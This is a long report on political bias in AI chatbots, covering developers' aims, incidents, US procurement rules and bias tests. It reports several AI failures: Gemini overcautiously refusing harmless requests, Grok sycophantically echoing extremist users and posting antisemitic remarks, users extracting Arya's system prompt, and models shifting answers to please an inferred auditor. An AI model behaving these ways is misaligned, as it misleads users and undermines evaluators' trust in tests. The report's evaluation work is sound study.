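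Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, offers an openly conservative chatbot called Arya. In April 2024, users got Arya to reveal its system prompt, which described it as unbiased and impartial but also instructed it to believe that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 presidential election was rigged. People can therefore learn little from a company's use of the word "unbiased" without seeing the rest of its instructions. However, users who pick Arya for its politics have at least some warning about what to expect.

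### Being fair and being seen as fair

These aims concern both what the model writes and what people think of it. Anthropic wants Claude to be unbiased and even-handed, and it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. OpenAI justifies objectivity by arguing that people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, which can show how people perceive the model as well as what it gets wrong.

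Anthropic's trait about not being identifiable as conservative or liberal is mostly an aim of the second kind. A model could satisfy it and still be slanted, for instance by keeping an even tone while choosing facts that help one side. A model with no slant could also fail if it accurately cited a statistic about racial disparities in sentencing, because many readers associate that statistic with Democrats and might guess at the model's politics from it. Training for this trait alone would reward the model for leaving the statistic out, which is presumably one reason Anthropic also asks for accuracy.

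A developer that pursues a fair reputation directly may gain trust that isn't warranted, unless its aims for the answers are equally demanding.

### What each training lever can fix

Developers have several ways to put their aims into practice, and each one reaches some causes of slant and misses others.

Developers can select training data by adding, removing or reweighting text. This is the only method that can supply arguments the model hasn't already been trained on. If most of the training text that defends the death penalty does so badly, an instruction to present both sides may produce one good argument and one poor one. In June 2025 Elon Musk proposed a drastic version of data selection, with Grok rewriting "the entire corpus of human knowledge" to correct errors and fill gaps, and xAI then training on the result.

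A developer that rebalanced its data would still have to decide what counts as balanced. Equalising the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues counted would not necessarily make the arguments on each side equally good, or make the data match public opinion or the evidence. Mistakes are also expensive to correct, because the developer has to train the model again.

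Anthropic described its character training in a 2024 post. The model writes messages that a user might send on a subject related to a trait. It then writes several responses to each message, meant to reflect the trait, and ranks them by how well they do so. Anthropic trains a second model on these rankings and uses it to reward the first.

This method suits correcting habits that appear across topics, such as volunteering opinions, using loaded terms or lecturing. The effect persists when someone uses the model without Anthropic's system prompt. But if the ranking model treats a loaded term as ordinary, it will reward that term. Ranking responses to one message at a time can also miss uneven treatment of opposing requests.

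A developer can change a system prompt within minutes, and outsiders can inspect it if the developer publishes it. The prompt applies to every conversation at once, so a badly chosen phrase can quickly do a lot of damage. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can substantially affect Claude's answers but isn't foolproof. Other businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values rather than Anthropic's political standards, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

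**Refusal rules.** In 2024 Google restricted Gemini from answering questions about elections in countries holding them and referred users to its search engine. A rule like this prevents errors about polling places and candidates. It doesn't correct any slant in the underlying model, which can still show in answers to questions the rule doesn't catch. The developer must also decide which questions are political, and a rule that blocked jokes about one party's leaders but not the other's would create a new slant.

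OpenAI comes close to rejecting refusal as a way to stay neutral. The 2025 Model Spec states that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", which is the same point as Montefiore's story of the father who stays out of his children's quarrel. The Model Spec also discourages vague answers. In an example about Tiananmen Square, OpenAI rejects an answer that dwells on the square's cultural importance and omits the 1989 massacre.

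**Personalisation.** OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions, and says these controls "don't change the facts". Personalisation can help when answers are too blunt for one user or too cautious for another, but it can't make an answer fair to people who disagree with the user.

The levels of authority in the 2025 Model Spec offer some protection against one-sided answers tailored to the user. What ChatGPT infers from stored conversations can override a guideline, but not a user-level rule such as objectivity, so the victims' group volunteer and the campaigner for the wrongly convicted should get the same balanced account unless they ask for something else. The 2026 version adds guidance on using memories and other context. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use a person's history to adjust its answers without overgeneralising, and should do so silently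 or naturally when possible. Silent adjustments may make conversation smoother, but users cannot tell when they happen. Records of real use are needed to establish how ChatGPT's memory affects its political answers in practice.

### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users found that Gemini depicted some historical groups, including German soldiers of the Second World War and the American Founding Fathers, as racially diverse when they were not. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within days.

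Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president responsible for the product, gave two causes in a company blog post. Google had tuned the image feature to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for a picture of someone walking a dog wouldn't always get a person of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

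Google's original aim was reasonable for open-ended requests, but Google erred in applying it to requests with a correct answer. OpenAI's Model Spec makes the same distinction between factual and other questions. Political critics and neutral engineers could both have called Google's result inaccurate, but many critics also took it as proof of Google's politics.

Google took about six months to fix the problem. In late August 2024, it restored the ability to generate images of people with a new image model, at first only for some paying users.

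There is little evidence of how the episode affected users' trust. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". Shares in Google's parent company fell by about 4% on the Monday after the pause, but that reflects investors' expectations, not users' beliefs. The episode remained a source cue seventeen months later, when the White House cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings as an example of what its order on "woke AI" should prevent.

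### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code that ran the account, which had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to match the extremist views of users in a thread when it should have refused to go along with them. The company removed the code and published the revised system prompt.

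By this explanation, the failure was mostly sycophancy, which fits Musk's comment that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. But two days before the posts, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published system prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. It removed the line on the day of the incident. Outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed, because that would require running the same model with and without each one. xAI maintained that the underlying language model was not the cause, but a model trained more firmly against antisemitism would probably have resisted the instructions better.

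Within days, users noticed a milder failure in Grok 4, a new version. It sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and had looked for the company's view instead. The company added a system prompt instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Apparently no one had told Grok to agree with Musk, so searching its instructions for political content would not have revealed the problem.

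The evidence on trust is again thin, and no published survey seems to have measured the same users' trust before and after either the Gemini or the Grok incident. Less than a week after the Grok posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, so at least one large customer was still willing to work with the company.

### US rules for AI that the government buys

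On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one such dogma.

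The order also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs. This is neutrality of aim, so Patten's objection applies, because an unintended slant wouldn't break the rule. The order exempts judgements that the user prompts or that are "readily accessible to the end user". On a literal reading, a developer could give its model a conservative or liberal system prompt if it showed the prompt to users, although the model would still have to meet the truth-seeking requirement.

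The order covers only what agencies buy, but it could still affect the chatbots that the public uses, because a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model for everyone. A company could also comply without changing its public product by using a separate system prompt for government customers, which would be much cheaper than a separate model.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed rules, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. Under them, an agency must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the rules by describing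 them as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

An agency may ask for more information if it thinks its planned use requires it. This can include details of training, system prompts, content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. A vendor may therefore have to share its bias test results with one agency but not another. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

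Under the memo, agencies should make compliance with these rules a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and they need to add the terms to existing contracts only where practicable. Merve Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts existing contracts under weak scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a serious problem because a vendor can choose a test that its model passes. An agency could reduce the problem by running its own comparisons, but most agencies have no agreed test to use.

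The order and the OMB memo remained in force in late 2026, and agencies were still turning them into contract terms. In May the Department of Energy (2026) told its procurement staff by letter that agencies must enforce both principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent out templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the principles into contracts. The official described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to its own purchases. The OMB memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

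The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, included a list of "unbiased AI principles" in a draft contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft. The final clause, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October 2026, drops the list and most uses of the term. It calls for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks.

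The government also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could call some content ideological as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a similar risk in the clause's wording on accuracy and objectivity, but thinks the shorter version leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did.

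Officials have also applied pressure outside the procurement rules. After David Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company, according to Fortune. Anthropic published its account of Claude's even-handedness soon afterwards. The timing suggests that criticism affected what the company published, but it is weaker evidence that criticism changed developers' aims. Anthropic had trained models on the political traits since early 2024, and OpenAI had published its commitment to objectivity by default eight days before the executive order.

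## Tests that score the answers for political balance

A developer can choose from several tests to show that its chatbot is balanced, and the result can depend on the choice. In mid-2026, one OpenAI model gave the most one-sided answers of six models in a Washington Post test, while another OpenAI model wrote the most neutral text of six in a Swedish test. To interpret such scores, readers need to know what the researchers asked the models to do and what they counted as slant.

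### OpenAI's neutral and charged questions

OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics taken from US party platforms and from cultural disputes such as gender roles. Each topic has one neutral question and four slanted ones: slightly liberal, slightly conservative, and an emotionally charged version of each. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question is worded as a demand to know why the military isn't stopping an invasion. The charged liberal one refers to racist militarisation and dying children.

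The LLM grader was GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the four models tested. It scored each answer for OpenAI's five kinds of political bias and gave an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI also wrote reference answers meant to show the objectivity it wanted, and used them to check the grader. Even these didn't score zero, so a low score above zero may only show that the grader is strict.

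The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that its two GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. From those scores, that would be a drop of three or four hundredths of the full scale. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little or no bias, and charged questions produced a moderate amount. When the models showed bias, they mostly presented an opinion as their own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

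Charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. The models may go along with liberal users more readily, or they may go along with everyone equally but start left of centre. Suppose a model's usual answer sits at −1, where zero is the centre and negative numbers are to the left, and a charged question moves it two points toward the user. A liberal then gets an answer at −3 and a conservative gets one at +1. The liberal's answer is three times as far from the centre, although both questions moved the model by the same amount.

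OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if one answer in a hundred is political, or up to 10% if one in a thousand is. OpenAI acknowledges that the low overall rate partly reflects how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

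The test covers US English, though OpenAI says early results show the same kinds of bias in other regions. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that the test also relies on OpenAI's own definitions. OpenAI left out answers that draw on web search, which can introduce its own slant. When researchers had five models with web search advise Japanese voters, all five recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though Japan has other left-wing parties. The researchers attributed this to the party's website being unusually open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block them.

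### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's test, Paired Prompts, measures even-handedness by comparing a model's answers to two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. The version Anthropic published in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs, which works out at one for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence.

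An LLM grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored three things. The main one is even-handedness, including whether the two answers offer equally strong evidence. The grader also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from other companies:

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses | Had a system prompt |
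|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | 31% or less | 9% or less | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | Near zero | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 31% or less | 9% or less | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

Anthropic first published 28% for how often Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views, and corrected it to 35% eleven days later.

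The gap between Claude and GPT-5 may be partly due to the test set-up. The Claude models ran with the Claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without a system prompt. However, Gemini also ran without one and scored highest.

The even-handedness score measures how similar the two answers are in quality, so a high score doesn't place a model in the political centre and a low one doesn't show which way it leans. A model could score 66% by giving conservatives worse answers, by giving liberals worse answers, or by doing each about half the time. The test is also less informative about open questions, such as whether states should abolish the death penalty, because the requests are written to reflect one side or the other.

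Anthropic checked whether the scores depended on the grader. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of even-handedness judgements and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. The correlation between Sonnet 4.5's scores and GPT-5's was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. These correlations are fairly high but are based on only a handful of models.

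The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read the disputed answers from a sample of 250 prompts and, according to an appendix, found two kinds of pairs that GPT-5 sometimes passed but Claude failed. In the first kind, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for instance because it said only that the issue was complex. In the second, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

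Claude's reading is closer to what even-handedness ought to mean. But the two graders had the same instructions, so the instructions alone don't determine what counts as equal. Some of the disagreement may also be technical. Claude graded by the probability it assigned to each verdict, while GPT-5 graded by writing out a verdict, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same pass mark for both.

Anthropic has continued to report the test for new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for the earlier Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of a position. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card*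 (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

Scores this high leave the test little room to distinguish between future models. They also can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures, because Anthropic updates the evaluation, which changes older models' scores. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 is more reliable, since both figures come from the same report.

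### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

A Washington Post test by Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, produced much less flattering results. He asked six models 30 questions from an earlier study in which Americans rated chatbot answers for slant. A system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check for consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

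The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The figure was 70% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving only left-leaning arguments in 7% of its answers and presenting both sides in 93%. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources.

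OpenAI and Google told the Post they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. SpaceX (which now owns xAI), DeepSeek and Gab did not reply.

A critic of the Post's method later tested Anthropic's objection by rerunning the questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removing the restrictions in stages. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

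| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The rerun under the Post's own instructions gave results close to the original, so the Post's result was probably not a fluke. Removing the word limit had a large effect, as one would expect, since thirty words is barely enough to state one argument and a reason for it. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" also seemed to matter, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side. However, the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

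For the last row of the table, the critic changed the set of questions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This left 95 of the 150 answers per model, which implies that 11 of the 30 questions were dropped. There is a good case for dropping the question on military conquest, because most Republicans would presumably reject conquest too, so an answer that only argues against it isn't partisan. But the fall from 34.0% to 15.8% comes from the change in questions, not a change in GPT-5.5's behaviour. Comparing 80% with 34.0% is a fairer way to judge the effect of the Post's instructions alone.

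Counting which sides appear in an answer can also hide a slant. An answer that mentions an argument for the death penalty, dismisses it in a clause and recommends abolition would count as a both-sides answer under the Post's method. The critic therefore scored the 95 remaining answers again for any sign of preference. By this stricter standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least somewhat, although only 10.5% took a solidly left-wing position overall. The Post's method had classed 15.8% of the same answers as slanted. For Claude, the stricter standard found some leftward preference in 29.5% of answers and a solidly left-wing position in none.

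The replication has weaknesses of its own. It covers only two of the six models, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's or Grok's figures would have fallen as far. Two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did most of the scoring, so each helped grade an older model from its own company. The scorers agreed closely with the Post's labels and with a few manual checks, but they disagreed with each other more often about answers written without the word limit, where one was more willing to count a brief mention of the right's view. The critic also thought the Post had exaggerated the problem, and already knew the Post's result when choosing the rule for fringe questions.

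Both tests used the developer interface (API), without ChatGPT's system prompt, memory or search. That may be why OpenAI couldn't reproduce the Post's findings.

A high share of both-sides answers isn't always desirable either. The Decoder objected that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

### Answers that shift with the person asking

Most tests hold the questioner constant, but Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied who was asking in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from the Political Compass Test (a popular online quiz), a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and Pew's surveys (1,540 questions). For the survey questions, they measured whether each model's answers were closer to those Democrats or Republicans had actually given.

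All six models leaned left on all three sources when they had no information about the questioner. On the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. The researchers then added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to 14–43%, so every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. When the questioner identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. The average shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left, by the researchers' measure of distance between sets of answers.

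A ceiling effect probably explains part of that ratio, because a model whose answers already match Democrats' on three questions in four can't move much further left. The pattern also fits OpenAI's finding about charged liberal questions, if models start left of centre and shift their answers towards the views of whoever is asking.

Törnberg and Schimmel also conclude that models lean left in tests partly because they infer that a researcher is asking and tailor their answers to what that researcher would want to hear. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted. With no information about the questioner, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive Democrat and 19% for a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely questioner in their own words, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of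 the time.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence that a stated party changes the answers. The researchers caution that a model's account of its reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. They also tried introducing the questioner as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework and a retiree filling in a survey. These introductions barely changed the answers. The largest shift was 0.035, compared with 0.47 when the questioner was introduced as a conservative Republican. A user who never mentions politics would therefore probably get much the same left-leaning choices as a researcher. However, multiple-choice questions may look like a researcher's work whoever claims to be asking them.

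The sentence about the conservative Republican is also ambiguous, since a model could read it as a request to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this may explain some of the shift, but argue that it can't explain all of it, because the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right. That argument isn't convincing, because if every model were imitating a conservative, they would all end up in roughly the same place, and those that started furthest left would move furthest.

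Questionnaires have other problems as measures of slant. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing statements in the Political Compass Test and only 20 left-wing ones, so a model that tends to agree would score to the right. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 older models on 89 political statements, phrasing each prompt in 30 ways. Scores often changed with the phrasing, and the Political Compass Test exaggerated the slant of some models, including GPT-3.5. Even so, models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left.

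### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on work that users might actually give them. Before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026, it combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters to politicians and social media posts. Each combination came in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, making 24,717 prompts. Every model received all of them, for a total of 148,302 attempts in Swedish.

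Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories from wholly for to wholly against, with a sixth for refusals. On average, models complied with prompts to argue in favor between 83% and 93% of the time, and with prompts to argue against between 97% and 99% of the time. Refusals made up 0.9% of the texts.

The models differed more in response to neutral prompts. OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than any other model. Grok wrote mostly purely supportive text on 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposal.

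That last result reflects the prompts as much as the models. The researchers' example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support. Bruinsma and colleagues also note that supporting a proposal isn't left-wing or right-wing in itself, because the proposals come from both sides.

To look for a party preference, the researchers compared the models' texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. They took the parties' positions from online guides that help voters find the party closest to their views. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, but the differences were small. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

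The closeness to the Social Democrats might not reflect agreement. The guides code a party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would score zero each time, so it would be closest to whichever party most often gave mild answers (−1 or +1). This matters most for OpenAI's model, which wrote the most neutral text.

The researchers had also prepared 540 texts for two people to classify by hand, but had not finished this check when they published. Until they do, the results depend on one LLM grader from the same family as one of the tested models. The study also did not include earlier conversations with a user. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology quotes Bruinsma as saying that the team next wants to examine what happens when a chatbot has the user's history.

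A Danish study reached a harsher conclusion. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties when users asked whom to vote for, and Stephanie Brandl, who led the study, considers them unsuitable for voting advice. Her team used a voter guide for the 2022 Danish election from Altinget, the news outlet that also supplied some of the Swedish proposals. The two studies covered different parties and models. They also set different tasks, because a model asked for a voting recommendation has to choose a party, which it can avoid when writing a policy brief.

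### Grok's changing position

Grok's apparent leaning varies more from test to test than that of any other well-known model, which shows how much the results depend on the method. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play to take eight models through 20 political scenarios, such as a city's decision to protect undocumented immigrants, with growing pressure to take a stand. Three LLM graders scored the political values in the answers from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between about 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −7.8.

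| Test | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Opposing requests on the same topic | 96% even-handed, with no direction measured |
| Khetan and Khetan, 2026 | Role-play under pressure | Slightly right of zero, but not significantly so |
| Schaul, June 2026 | 30-word answers | 40% left-only, but more right-leaning answers than any other model |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, September 2026 | Writing tasks in Swedish | Right of the other models on migration, crime and gender, and almost equally close to the main centre-left and centre-right parties |

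The Post and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3, so different versions of Grok can't fully explain the pattern. Their results are also more compatible than they look. The Swedish study compared Grok with other models, and a model can be the most right-wing of six while still leaning left on most questions. The Post counted how often Grok argued for only one side.

Grok's position also depends on the subject, which an average over all topics would hide. In the Swedish study, it scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five models averaged about zero. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.5 and the others averaged +0.8. According to The Decoder, Grok also took a purely right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test. The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI intervened on certain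 topics. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, connects Grok's answers to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. Either explanation would account for Grok resembling its competitors on most questions and differing on a few that Musk cares about, but neither test can show what xAI did in training.

Khetan and Khetan checked their graders by having them score a deliberately balanced response, which received 15.5 instead of zero. If 15.5 is the graders' centre, Grok's average is about 23 points to the right of it, and the average for Claude, the lowest of the other seven, is only about nine points to the left. The results would then show a group of mildly liberal models and one conservative, instead of a clearly liberal group and one centrist. This correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced response.

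### Why a score can't show what readers see

These tests are most reliable when they compare answers under conditions that differ in one respect. The replication of the Post's test is good evidence that a word limit makes GPT-5.5's answers more one-sided, and Törnberg and Schimmel's work is good evidence that a stated party changes a model's choices. Several American tests find that most models lean left when they lean at all. These tests have different flaws, so their shared finding is more credible than any one of them. The size of the lean is much less certain, and no test supports a single figure for how slanted ChatGPT is.

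Users may not notice bias that a grader would catch, partly because a grader using Anthropic's method reads both answers in a pair. A user who asks for a speech in favour of the death penalty reads only one, and if it is feeble, may conclude that the case is weak or that the chatbot writes badly. Users may also see bias in an even-handed pair. A strong speech that someone requested for one side can look like propaganda to a person who comes across it alone, even if the chatbot's speech for the other side is just as strong.

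A grader also gives each answer a single score, which can't represent the opposite reactions that partisans may have to it. More agreement between graders wouldn't help, because the disagreement between partisans is what one would want to measure. Anthropic's human graders agreed less often than its models did. Carelessness could explain this, but so could real differences in what people consider fair, and an agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two.

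The tests also leave out source cues and the conversation so far. Their scales do not correspond to any known threshold of perception, so OpenAI's 30% reduction might be obvious to people who use ChatGPT every day or far too small for anyone to notice.

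## People's ratings of chatbot answers for political slant

In 2025, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models made by eight companies. Each person made 18 judgements, for a total of 180,126.

The researchers gave every model 30 political questions, on subjects such as gun control, school vouchers and whether Russia is an ally. Hall thinks the political quizzes other researchers use don't resemble the way people talk to chatbots, so the team tried to ask what a typical user might. According to Harrison, they also asked raters what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of their suggestions. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes two of the questions: whether the United States should enact additional tariffs or not, and whether the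 federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is. Naming two options may make a model more likely to pick one.

Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased* describes the raters as a nationally representative sample, while Shibu describes them as Americans who use AI. People who avoid chatbots might judge the answers differently.

### From paired judgements to a slant score

Raters compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked raters which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then about the direction of the bias. The researchers scored each model by averaging these judgements.

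The invented example below uses the simplest scoring rule that fits this description. An answer gets −1 from a rater who thinks it favours Democrats, +1 from one who thinks it favours Republicans, and 0 from one who sees no bias. Five people compare two answers about the death penalty:

| Rater | Which answer is biased? | Toward whom? | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Democrats | −1 | 0 |
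| 2 | Both | Democrats | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Neither | | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | X | Republicans | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | X | Democrats | −1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **−0.4** | **−0.2** |

A model's overall score is its average rating across all answers and raters. In the study, OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02.

A score like o3's could come from very different sets of judgements. If 17 raters in 100 thought the answers favoured Democrats and the rest saw no bias, the average would be −0.17. The average would be the same if 50 saw a bias toward Democrats, 33 saw one toward Republicans and 17 saw none. Only in the second case do most raters see bias, and they disagree about its direction. Grimmer's team also calculated the share of each model's answers that people considered biased, which distinguishes the two cases.

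Scores for single topics are less certain than overall scores. If the researchers had spread the judgements evenly over 24 models and 30 questions, each model would have received about 250 judgements per question. By the scoring rule above, that is enough to detect a slant of about 0.1 but not one of 0.02, so a topic found to have "no slant" could still have a small one.

Comparing answers in pairs may also affect the ratings. A mildly left-leaning answer could look neutral next to a strongly left-leaning one. If most of the answers in the study leaned the same way, raters might have adjusted to them and understated the slant that all the models shared. Chatbot users normally see only one answer.

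### Results by company and by the rater's party

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

Raters perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, which had the weakest. Raters of both parties ranked Elon Musk's xAI second to OpenAI. On average, models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Anthropic and Meta fell between OpenAI's and Google's.

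The fourfold difference exaggerates the gap because Google's average was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number produces a large ratio even when the two scores are near each other. The scores for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only 0.15. The topic counts reported by Fox Business give a clearer picture. Raters saw o3 as left-leaning on 27 topics and neutral on three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro as left-leaning on six, right-leaning on three and neutral on 21. Slant on contested questions was therefore not inevitable for a model of that time.

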